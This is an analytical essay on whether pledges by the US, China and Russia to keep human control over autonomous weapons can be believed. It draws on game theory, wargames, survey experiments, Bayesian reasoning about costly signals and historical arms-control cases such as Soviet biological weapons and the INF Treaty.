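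In a 1976 book he had described the two dangers as rival explanations of war, the spiral model and the deterrence model. According to course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, misperception leads to war in both models, but the misperceptions are opposite. In the spiral model, threats make a state that was only afraid more hostile, while in the deterrence model, concessions encourage a state that wanted conquest. A policy that is right for one kind of rival can therefore make the other kind more dangerous, and a government has to choose before it knows which kind it faces.

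The PLA Daily has long assured its readers that a human commander has final authority in war. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the Chinese military may no longer be able to keep this promise. If so, an American planner who relied on it might prepare to defeat Chinese drones by jamming the links to their operators, and then find that the drones kept attacking.

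### A game of waiting and deploying

A simple game shows how much doubt it takes to start a race to deploy. Two states each have an autonomous weapon that needs more testing. Each must either finish testing first or deploy now, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other's payoffs mirror them.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
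| State waits | 4 | 0 |
| State deploys | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best if both wait, because they end up with reliable weapons and no new danger. A state that deploys alone gains a temporary lead but has a weapon it cannot fully trust. If both deploy, neither gains a lead and both risk accidents. A state does worst if it waits while its rival deploys.

Jervis ranked the outcomes of disarmament in the same order, using Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts that the others will stay may therefore chase a rabbit himself.

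Let *p* be the chance that the rival waits. The average payoff is 4*p* from waiting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from deploying. Waiting is better only if 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which means *p* must exceed two thirds. A state that sees a 60% chance that its rival will wait expects 2.4 from waiting and 2.6 from deploying, so it deploys. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from waiting and 2.8 from deploying, so it waits.

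A planner can therefore think a rival's pledge is probably sincere and still rush to deploy. If the rival would really have waited, the state that deploys gets 3 instead of 4, and if the rival responds by deploying too, both get 2. Wrongly trusting a rival does more immediate harm, because a state that waits while its rival deploys gets 0 instead of the 2 it would have got by deploying.

The threshold depends on how badly a state suffers when its trust is misplaced. If the payoff for waiting alone were 1 instead of 0, because the state had good defences against drones, waiting would become the better choice once *p* passed one half. Jervis argued more generally that states that can survive being cheated have time to see what a rival does, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

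When a third country is involved, each country needs more confidence in each rival before it will wait. Suppose the United States thinks there is an 80% chance that China will wait and, independently, an 80% chance that Russia will. The chance that both wait is only 64%. If deployment by either rival would reduce the American payoff to 0, the United States would deploy even though it thought each rival was probably sincere.

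The game leaves out a great deal. Each state moves once, whereas real militaries watch each other for years and can match a rival's deployment later. Jervis thought that breaking a large bargain into small steps made cooperation easier, because a state that is cheated at one step loses little. Real deployment also comes in degrees, since a military can send a weapon to one unit or shorten only some of its trials. The game treats each state as a single player, but a testing office, a combat command and the companies that sell the drones may want different things. It also assumes peace, but Russia is at war in Ukraine and may benefit from an early deployment whatever Washington does.

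Officials can make a cruder omission than the one in the game. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, and favoured building, but it never considered that neither might build. An official who asks only whether the United States will be ahead of China in autonomous weapons or behind it also leaves out the best outcome, in which neither builds them.

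### Taking a malfunction for an order

China has said that all its weapons must remain under human control. If that pledge is false but a rival believes it, an accident can look deliberate. Suppose a Chinese uncrewed boat accidentally fires on an American destroyer near Taiwan. If the Americans believe the pledge, they will infer that somebody ordered the attack.

Militaries can also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident. If the Americans are convinced that Beijing is too cautious to start a fight, they may accept an attack as a software fault and lose time they need to defend themselves. A government testing an opponent's reactions could exploit that trust by blaming a malfunction.

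US officials' mistakes about their own policy create the same problem for Chinese officers. Several officials have wrongly said that a person must approve every attack. A Chinese commander who believed them would assume that a person had approved every American shot, including one from a ship's defensive gun in automatic mode.

Two incidents in 1983 show how such judgements can affect the risk of escalation, even without autonomous weapons. A Soviet warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be an error. The Soviet Union also raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) attributes part of that scare to VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators had fed it mostly data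 that confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. Software that a military uses to judge a rival's intentions can similarly reproduce the military's own distrust.

### What the wargames found

RAND, a US research organisation, ran an early wargame on these questions and reported the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The study covered conventional rather than nuclear crises. During the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

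A signal of this kind works only if the rival notices and understands it. If one side tried to warn the other by changing its drones' software to make them more autonomous, the other might miss the change or mistake it for preparation to attack. Wong and colleagues called their study exploratory and recommended playing out more scenarios. Their game predates large-scale drone warfare in Ukraine, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

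*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger game from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. In it, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait in 2026. In the first round, the teams set rules for using a new AI weapon. The organisers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. In the second round, the president had used the weapon whatever the team advised, and it had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. The organisers then told each team, again at random, either that China was trying to escalate or that it was trying to preserve the status quo.

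China's posture had a detectable effect on what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This fits Jervis's emphasis on how leaders judge a rival's intentions. The effects are not directly comparable, however, because the organisers varied the weapon before the misfire and China's posture after it. With only 48 teams, the game could also have missed a modest effect of accuracy.

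After the accident, about 65% of the teams that had acted to calm the crisis in the first round took aggressive action in the second, with a margin of roughly 15 percentage points either way. Among teams that had acted aggressively from the start, 94% did so. Because all the teams knew that the weapon had not performed as intended, the game measured how Americans respond after their own side's accident. It did not test whether China would believe that it was an accident.

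In autumn 2025 the Hoover Institution ran a version in which Americans played the Chinese leadership. Keating (2026), a correspondent for the news site Vox, took part and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. The players were a bipartisan group of staffers and China specialists in Washington. They could switch on an AI system to coordinate Chinese ships' defences, which had been 95% accurate in tests. Every group chose to keep a human in the loop. In the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. American politicians then demanded retaliation, and the US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy.

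The Chinese side in this game chose restraint, but the Americans in the scenario responded as if it had not. The organisers scripted both the malfunction and the American response, so the game does not show how likely either would be. The players' unanimous caution is better evidence, but the players were Americans guessing how Chinese generals would think, and they may have assumed the generals would think as they do.

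Other research gives reasons to doubt the wider alarm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals was unlikely to affect how people perceived the risk of escalation. Writers in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, note that wargames usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and that they strongly bias players towards action. That bias could inflate the number of aggressive choices in the Hoover games. The two games also share an organiser and a basic plot, so they are not fully independent tests.

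### What the survey experiments found

Survey experiments reach more people and control the conditions better. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three in Britain on how people respond when a rival lets a machine make a nuclear decision. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had issued a vague warning to NATO. They then read one of two explicit threats to use a nuclear weapon if NATO sent missiles or strike aircraft. Putin would decide whether to launch in one version, while an AI system would launch automatically in the other.

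| Participants | Date | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | September 2023 | Each read one explicit threat; the text stressed that Putin or a computer would make the final decision |
| About 1,060 members of the public | February 2024 | Same design, without that sentence |
| 117 members of the UK Parliament | October 2024 | Same wording as in February, but each read both threats |

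In the 2023 experiment, people who read about the automatic system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack more than 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more willing to give in: some 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Across all three experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz found some support, though inconsistent, for the idea that automation makes threats more credible or effective.

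A government normally wants rivals to believe that it keeps people in control of its weapons, but a leader trying to frighten an opponent may have a reason to exaggerate how much the machines decide. A rival who believes the exaggeration could prepare for a threat that does not exist.

The experiments also support part of Jervis's argument. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat made the public see Russia as more dangerous, support significantly higher defence spending and turn against nuclear disarmament. In the 2023 experiment, though, an automatic system that removed the human decision did not add significantly to these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that alarm was already too high to rise much further.

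Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. If other politicians think the same way, the people who manage a crisis may be slower than ordinary citizens to suspect a malfunction.

The scenario removed the uncertainty that matters most when a military publishes a policy of restraint. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those in the automated group learned that the system was switched on. A real government would have to judge such claims from poor evidence. The results may also not apply to a drone that attacks a warship, because the scenario concerned nuclear weapons.

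Surveys on conventional weapons have mostly not asked whether people believe a rival's promises. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China, and it did not change significantly when the enemy was an aggressive state instead of a terrorist group. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examined public support for military AI in nine countries. Neither study asked about a rival's promises. A more direct test would show American and Chinese officers the same incident and vary only what the other side had pledged.

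### Whether states would race anyway

Misreading may matter little if states seek an advantage whatever they believe about each other's pledges. They would do so if Qi is right that China and the United States each want to shift the balance in their own favour. In the game above, this could mean that deploying alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Each state then does better by deploying, whether its rival waits (5 against 4) or deploys (2 against 0). Even a pledge that the other side fully believed would not change its choice. Jervis calls this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

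Several pieces of evidence favour Qi's view. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes anxiety in Chinese military writing. That anxiety comes from American capabilities and plans, which can create pressure without any misreading. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if better use of AI let the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes distinguishes spirals fed by misperception from tragic ones, which come from security competition. States in a tragic spiral may read each other correctly and still arm.

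Overconfidence in one's own technology can be as dangerous as fear of a rival's. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover wargames, found that players in an earlier game overestimated a cyber weapon that could disrupt an enemy's nuclear command. The instructions said that its effects were uncertain, but players in a desperate position disregarded this. According to Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, their overestimation made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. A RAND report for the US Air Force, which covers deterrence as a whole and not only autonomous weapons, concludes that individual technologies usually enable a failure of deterrence but are seldom its main cause.

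Other evidence suggests that beliefs about the rival still matter. In 2016, Robert Work warned that Washington might reconsider its limits if rivals automated first. If he meant this, American restraint depended on reading China and Russia correctly. The Hoover teams also changed their response when China's posture changed. Jervis adds that a Prisoner's Dilemma without a fixed end can come to resemble the stag hunt, because each side would give up the chance to cheat if it knew that the other had done so. Each side would need stronger evidence of this than a published promise. Inspection could provide it, as could a costly signal, meaning an act that an insincere state would find too burdensome to imitate.

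Qi's argument therefore casts more doubt on the link between disbelief and hasty deployment than on the danger of crisis errors. States that seek an advantage would hurry their weapons into service anyway. But that would put a larger number of poorly tested weapons near each other, and states would have more need to tell a malfunction from an ordered action. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise treats arms racing and miscalculation as separate ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

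Qi expects the competition to continue but recommends a channel for AI incidents, through which the two governments could check whether an incident was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". They would share its time, the area affected, their confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it, and leave blame for later. This could help if both governments wanted to stop an accident from growing. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message, and the other side would again have to decide whether to believe it.

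## What earlier arms pledges show about belief and disbelief

The three governments have made promises about other weapons, and in some cases defectors, archives or inspectors later revealed what the state that made the promise was doing. Those cases make it possible to compare what a rival believed with what was true.

### Biological weapons: a true promise doubted and a false one trusted

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to make biological weapons. The US government destroyed its stocks while American and foreign reporters watched, and began turning laboratories over to cancer research (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Britain proposed a treaty that would have banned research on these weapons and allowed on-site checks. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions from the final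 text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme.

Western governments largely trusted the Biological Weapons Convention. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that they closed intelligence desks and cut budgets while the Soviet Union built Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that hid weapons work behind ordinary biotechnology. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and American diplomats protested repeatedly, but Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of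 its institutes, defected in October 1989.

Many Soviet insiders thought Nixon was lying when he renounced biological weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalls in Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999), "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still working on them and that they had to keep up.

Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers also misread American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", which would harm only people with a particular genetic weakness. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, so officers who assumed American journals worked the same way would have taken it for policy. This is an inference, because the Soviet files remain closed. PLA or Russian readers could make this mistake today with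 an American officer's article on drone swarms.

The United States had itself given the Soviet Union a reason for doubt. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they had a double agent falsely report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. Leitenberg writes that the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the operation ended by the middle of that year. A few months later, the Soviet Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

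Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever" in deceiving Moscow. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's standard history of the Soviet programme (2012) suggested that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). In 2014, however, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be right if the false reports increased anthrax production in a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

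According to a presentation of the book from CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, no available Politburo paper mentions the deception and no informant had heard of it. The absence from the papers proves little, because the ones Leitenberg describes date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The informants' ignorance is somewhat better evidence, though few of them had access to the highest-level discussions.

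Domestic motives explain the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme at least as well as disbelief does. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering. He reportedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended. If so, they spread doubts they did not share because those doubts justified the work.

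In December 1991, thirteen Soviet officials finally inspected four American sites of their own choosing. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, an officer tasted a suspicious grey powder and found it was road salt. In Arkansas, another stopped the bus to climb a water tower. Alibek, who had spent years hiding Soviet laboratories from foreigners, noticed dust on the floors, cracked insulation and a discarded notebook from 1973. He concluded that the Americans had stopped, but the officers with him were not convinced. Alibek's superiors then sent the Kremlin the delegation's report with a summary claiming the visit had proved that an American weapons programme existed.

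Alibek's memoir is not reliable on every point. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas found the Soviet Union never completed the germ-carrying SS-18 missile he describes. But here he is describing what he saw himself. If his account is right, inspection can persuade an expert without changing a government's official view when the officials who write the report depend on the threat for their budgets.

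American and British experts had visited Soviet sites earlier that year and left even more suspicious, according to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). Inspectors might therefore have exposed the programme in the 1970s if the treaty had allowed inspections. They would have had to judge equipment that also had peaceful uses, since a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, but civilian work never made up more than about 15% of Biopreparat's activity.

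Hoffman's documents also show Soviet officials deceiving each other. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed exchanging some information with Washington, but the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, blocked it. In May the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a selective and misleading account of the programme. A Chinese or Russian diplomat in Geneva who promises human control over weapons may likewise be sincere but poorly informed.

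### The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first

In June 1982 Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev promised at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first. Western governments gave the promise little weight, partly because they had watched Soviet forces train. The CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Employment of Nuclear Weapons in a Conflict with NATO* (1978) examined Warsaw Pact exercises since at least 1970 and found that the simulated fighting generally escalated quickly until both sides launched their first nuclear strikes almost simultaneously.

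After German reunification, historians could check this suspicion against East German military records. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, found that the alliance had long rehearsed an offensive meant to reach the English Channel within days. Exercises with simulated nuclear strikes continued until 1990. *Combing the Cold War Archives*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on declassified Czech papers, dates the end of planning for a pre-emptive nuclear war to 1986, four years after Brezhnev's promise.

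These records justify Western caution but do not prove that Brezhnev was lying. An army can plan a conventional offensive and still intend to leave the first nuclear strike to its enemy. The most dramatic document from the Polish archives, a Soviet scenario for nuclear war in Europe, apparently dates from 1979, according to The Washington Times (2006), so it cannot show whether plans changed after 1982.

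Pre-emption was the hardest case for the promise. CIA analysts judged that Soviet leaders would approve first use for only two reasons, to pre-empt a large NATO nuclear strike or to avoid general defeat, and that Warsaw Pact theorists took only the first seriously. This judgement seems to come from a report the National Security Archive (2025) has published. A Soviet general who fired because he thought NATO was about to fire would have broken the promise as an American understood it, but he might have believed he was defending against a nuclear war that NATO had already started.

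In May 1987 the whole Warsaw Pact adopted a doctrine that ruled out first use of nuclear weapons. Fritz Streletz, a senior East German general, explained it to his country's leader in *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (1987). This internal letter is better evidence than a speech at the UN, because Streletz was not trying to impress foreigners. Even so, the simulated nuclear strikes continued for three more years.

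Eastern leaders misread NATO in much the same way. According to the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* (2003), East German spies obtained the alliance's actual war plans, which were essentially defensive, but East German and Soviet leaders took them for a cover for a coming first strike. The leaders interpreted the plans to fit what they already feared, so having a rival's secret documents did not settle whether its public promises were true, as analysts often hope it would.

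Outsiders could watch Soviet exercises and warhead storage sites, but they could not directly check the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because it concerned a decision that leaders would make in a war. Moscow could also withdraw the promise at any time, and Russia did so in its military doctrine of November 1993.

### China's promise since 1964

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time or under any circumstances". It has repeated the promise ever since. American analysts still disagree about whether China would keep it in a war, and no archive has opened that could settle the question.

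Sceptics point to statements by Chinese officers and to the weapons China is building. In 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a PLA general, told foreign journalists that China might answer an American conventional attack on its territory with nuclear weapons. Beijing said he was giving a personal opinion. The Pentagon has told Congress that China would probably consider nuclear use if conventional strikes threatened its nuclear forces, or if defeat threatened the Communist Party's survival. The Pentagon's estimate of the Chinese arsenal rose from the low 200s in 2020 to about 600 warheads in 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030.

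Analysts who take seriously China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first point out that for decades its force was poorly suited to doing so. China kept its arsenal small and is thought to have stored most warheads apart from their missiles, which slows any launch. A larger force would also help China retaliate after an American attack, so the new missile silos in its western deserts do not show whether Beijing wants to be able to strike first. The sceptics' strongest reply is that conditions have changed, because a country gives up much more by promising not to fire first when it has 1,000 warheads than when it has a few vulnerable missiles.

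In April 2013 a Chinese defence white paper left out China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment asked in the *New York Times* whether the policy was changing. Taylor Fravel, an MIT specialist on Chinese strategy, replied in *The Diplomat* that it was not, and the next white paper, in 2015, included the promise again. The November 2025 white paper likewise omitted China's call for a ban on some autonomous weapons from its passage on military AI. The 2013 episode is a reason to wait for the next text before treating such an omission as a new policy.

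### Missiles that inspectors could count

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors could visit declared bases at short notice, and for 13 years they staffed a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country.

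The Soviet factory in Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, which had a stage that looked much like a stage of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore measured large containers as they left the gate, and could X-ray some of them.

The Americans could believe that the missiles were gone without judging Gorbachev's character. In the same years, his government kept the missile treaty but broke another by running a biological weapons programme, which it denied having. A general view of whether Moscow was honest would therefore have misled the Americans about one of the treaties.

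Confidence in the INF Treaty faded in the years after its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the launch canister of the missile, the 9M729, and said its range was 480 kilometres, just inside the treaty's limit. American officials did not attend, arguing that looking at a missile's canister does not show how far it can fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

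### What a limit on autonomy leaves to see

Limits on autonomy apply to software and procedure. Suppose a drone's program requires an operator to confirm each target. Engineers could remove that step in an update, or a commander could turn it off with a setting, and the drone would look the same. Counting drones would therefore not show whether the step was still in place. Inspectors who read the program would learn how that copy worked, but not which version crews would load in a war. Governments would also hesitate to show a rival the program, because it could reveal how to deceive the drone.

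The Soviet biological programme included something similar. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight "mobilization" plants that could have begun making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order, which gave Moscow the capacity without most of the stock. A military that has already tested autonomous attack software could hold a similar reserve and might need hours instead of a year to use it.

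| Promise | What it limited | What outsiders could observe | How quickly a state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renunciation of biological weapons | Stocks, factories and offensive research | Destroyed stocks and converted buildings | Months or years |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | A decision in wartime | Exercises, and where warheads are stored | At once |
| INF Treaty | Missiles and launchers | Destroyed missiles and factory exits | Years |
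| A rule that a person approves each attack | Software and crew procedure | Training, radio links and test records, in part | Hours, if the software exists |

Among earlier arms pledges, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first is most like a limit on autonomy. In both cases, the hardware is the same whether or not the state means to keep its word, and a single order can end the restraint.

A military has to prepare its people and equipment for the way it means to fight, and some of that preparation is visible. The CIA learned more about Soviet nuclear plans from exercises than it could have from speeches. Crews who expect to approve each attack have to practise doing so, often over a jammed radio link. A foreign intelligence service that intercepts their signals may be able to tell whether drones in an exercise wait for approval before they strike.

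A drone's communications equipment is another clue to whether people control it. A drone with no receiver cannot take orders after launch, so nobody can supervise it or call it off. A good radio link is weaker evidence of human control, because the drone may still attack without using it. Test records would reveal more, since a weapon meant to choose its own targets needs trials in which it does so, and years of consistent results would be hard to forge. But armed forces usually keep such records secret, so a rival would see them only if the owner agreed.

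This evidence can expose a false promise more easily than it can confirm a true one. If Chinese or American crews regularly trained with drones that attacked after losing contact, it would be hard to maintain that people approve every strike. If the crews always trained with an operator in charge, a rival would know only how they behave in peacetime. The Soviet officers who toured the Arkansas site in 1991 faced a similar limit. Dust and disused equipment showed that weapons work had stopped in those buildings, but the officers could still suspect a site they had not asked to see.

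## What would make a pledge of restraint believable

A government still building banned missiles would have struggled to get them past the American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory, so the inspectors did not need to trust Moscow. A promise about autonomous weapons becomes believable in the same way, if a state that planned to break it would find it hard or expensive to make. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) states that a credible signal must be costly to a dishonest sender, though not necessarily to an honest one. Most published pledges of restraint fail this test, since a foreign ministry can issue a position paper without changing any weapons.

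### What a reader should conclude from a promise

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is restrained, meaning it will finish testing its autonomous weapon before deploying it. The rival then publishes a pledge to do so. The analyst expects 90% of restrained states to publish such a pledge, but also 70% of unrestrained ones, because pledges are so easy to make.

Of 1,000 rivals of this kind, 300 would be restrained. Of those, 270 would make the pledge, as would 490 of the 700 unrestrained ones. Only 270 of the 760 states that pledge would be restrained, so the pledge raises the analyst's estimate from 30% to about 36%.

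Now suppose the rival does something that 90% of restrained states would do but only 10% of unrestrained ones. This time 270 restrained and 70 unrestrained states take the step, so the analyst's estimate of the chance that the rival is restrained rises to 270 out of 340, or about 79%.

By Bayes' theorem, if *r* is the analyst's starting estimate of the probability that a state is restrained, *a* the share of restrained states that would send the signal and *b* the share of unrestrained states that would, the new estimate is *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*). The estimate rises a lot only if *a* is much larger than *b*. For the pledge, *a* is about 1.3 times *b*, and for the costly act it is nine times *b*.

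In the deployment game, a state does better by waiting only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to wait. The costly act raises the analyst's estimate above that threshold, while the pledge leaves it far below. To cross the threshold, an analyst who starts at 30% needs a signal that restrained states are almost five times as likely to send as unrestrained ones. If 90% of restrained states would send it, fewer than about 19% of unrestrained states can be willing to do the same.

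Repeating a pledge that is easy to make insincerely adds little to its credibility, because a government willing to publish one insincere statement will usually publish the next. China's frequent repetition of its standard wording on human control therefore adds almost nothing after the first time. Even if each statement were independent evidence, an analyst would need seven of them to be more than two-thirds confident that the pledge was sincere.

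Refusing to make an easy pledge has a larger effect than making it. Only 30 restrained states would refuse, compared with 210 unrestrained ones, so a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a state is restrained from 30% to 12.5%. Governments therefore have a reason to keep issuing statements that their rivals do not believe.

These percentages are illustrative, and the shares are the analyst's own guesses about other governments. If a more suspicious analyst thought that 60% of unrestrained states would also take the costly step, the estimate would rise only to 39%. Real leaders also differ in how credible they find such signals. In a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that costly signals affected how members judged another state's resolve. How credible they found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy,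 not on their military or political experience.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling used game theory to work out how the United States could credibly threaten to fight for its interests around the world. He concluded that a state can make its commitments more credible by tying its own hands, according to Reiter (2025) in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*.

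*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of signal, and most later research uses this distinction. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's game model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though the ability to do so creates a greater risk of war.

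Fearon was writing about leaders who want to look ready to fight, whereas a government that promises restraint wants to look harmless. The costs work in the same way, but instead of feeling forced to start a war they have publicly threatened, leaders who have publicly promised restraint may feel forced to keep waiting after a rival has deployed, which is the worst outcome in the deployment game.

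Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types differ both in when the state pays and in whether payment depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives four types. In Quek's example, building an American nuclear base abroad is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it each year is an installment cost, which Quek roughly estimates at $260 million a year for one NATO base. A state pays a reducible cost at the start and can recover it by keeping its word.

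CSET applied all four types to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The last column of the table extends them to autonomous weapons.

| Type | When the state pays | CSET's examples for AI | Possible equivalent for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models | A law that the legislature will defend |
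| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, large testing facilities | Scrapping weapons while foreign observers watch |
| Installment costs | In the future, whatever it does | Sustained verification, accounting for chips in data centres | Regular inspections over many years |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping its word | More interpretable models, alternative design principles | Expensive jam-resistant radio links, whose value depends on operators using them |

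CSET counts policy statements and UN votes as examples of tying hands, but by its own definition they qualify only if somebody penalizes the government for reversing its position.

Low-cost signals may also achieve little. Quek tested the four types in controlled experiments and found that sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. If the result carries over to governments, a token inspection would be wasted effort, but a modest purchase that makes sense only for a military that intends to supervise its weapons might make its pledge more believable.

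### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Yoder argues that states find it systematically harder to signal good intentions than to signal that they will fight, and all of the reasons apply to autonomous weapons.

Even an honest state often takes a risk when it tries to reassure a rival, because many of the gestures that could do so leave it more exposed to attack. A country determined to fight, by contrast, loses little by demonstrating it. Suppose only half of restrained states, instead of 90%, would take the step in the earlier example, because the others fear for their own defence. Seeing the step would still raise the analyst's estimate to 68%. But if the rival doesn't take it, the analyst can conclude less than before, because many restrained states would not have taken it either.

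Promises are also less believable when the balance of power may change. A weaker state may show restraint because stronger states constrain it, and it may stop once it catches up. Chinese military authors mostly believe that their country trails the United States in military AI, so a limit China adopted now would be weak evidence of what it would do with a clear lead. A limit that a government accepts before its autonomous weapons work well is also weak evidence, because the government gives up very little by accepting it.

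Rivals may not know which of a state's intentions a gesture reflects. A state that wants to look friendly will let others think its cooperation on a minor matter reflects its intentions on a major one. Beijing's nuclear agreement with Washington, for example, may show only that it fears an accidental nuclear war, not what it plans to do with drones.

Intentions can also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, studied how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that most signalling models treat a state's character as fixed, although governments and the people in them change. An analyst who is 79% sure that a rival is restrained today, and who sees an 80% chance that its restraint will survive the next change of leadership, should put the chance of lasting restraint at about 63%, which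 is below the threshold again.

Patell and Guest doubt that public promises alone would reassure an adversary. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. Their subject is far more dramatic than drones. They find that reassurance becomes more feasible when adversaries are unsure of US capabilities and intentions, since such adversaries need only enough reassurance to keep them from acting on their fears.

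A state can also lower the confidence it needs before trusting a rival's pledge. Good defences against drones reduce the threshold in the deployment game from two thirds to one half. An analyst who starts out 30% confident that the rival is restrained would then reach the threshold after seeing a signal that restrained states are two and a half times as likely as others to send.

### Statements and votes since 2024

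The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the only joint commitment by Washington and Beijing on the list below. In the collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University describes it as a clear red line. He explains that it is hard to build on because the two governments consider nuclear forces too sensitive for much openness, have no good way to verify each other's command systems, and trust each other little.

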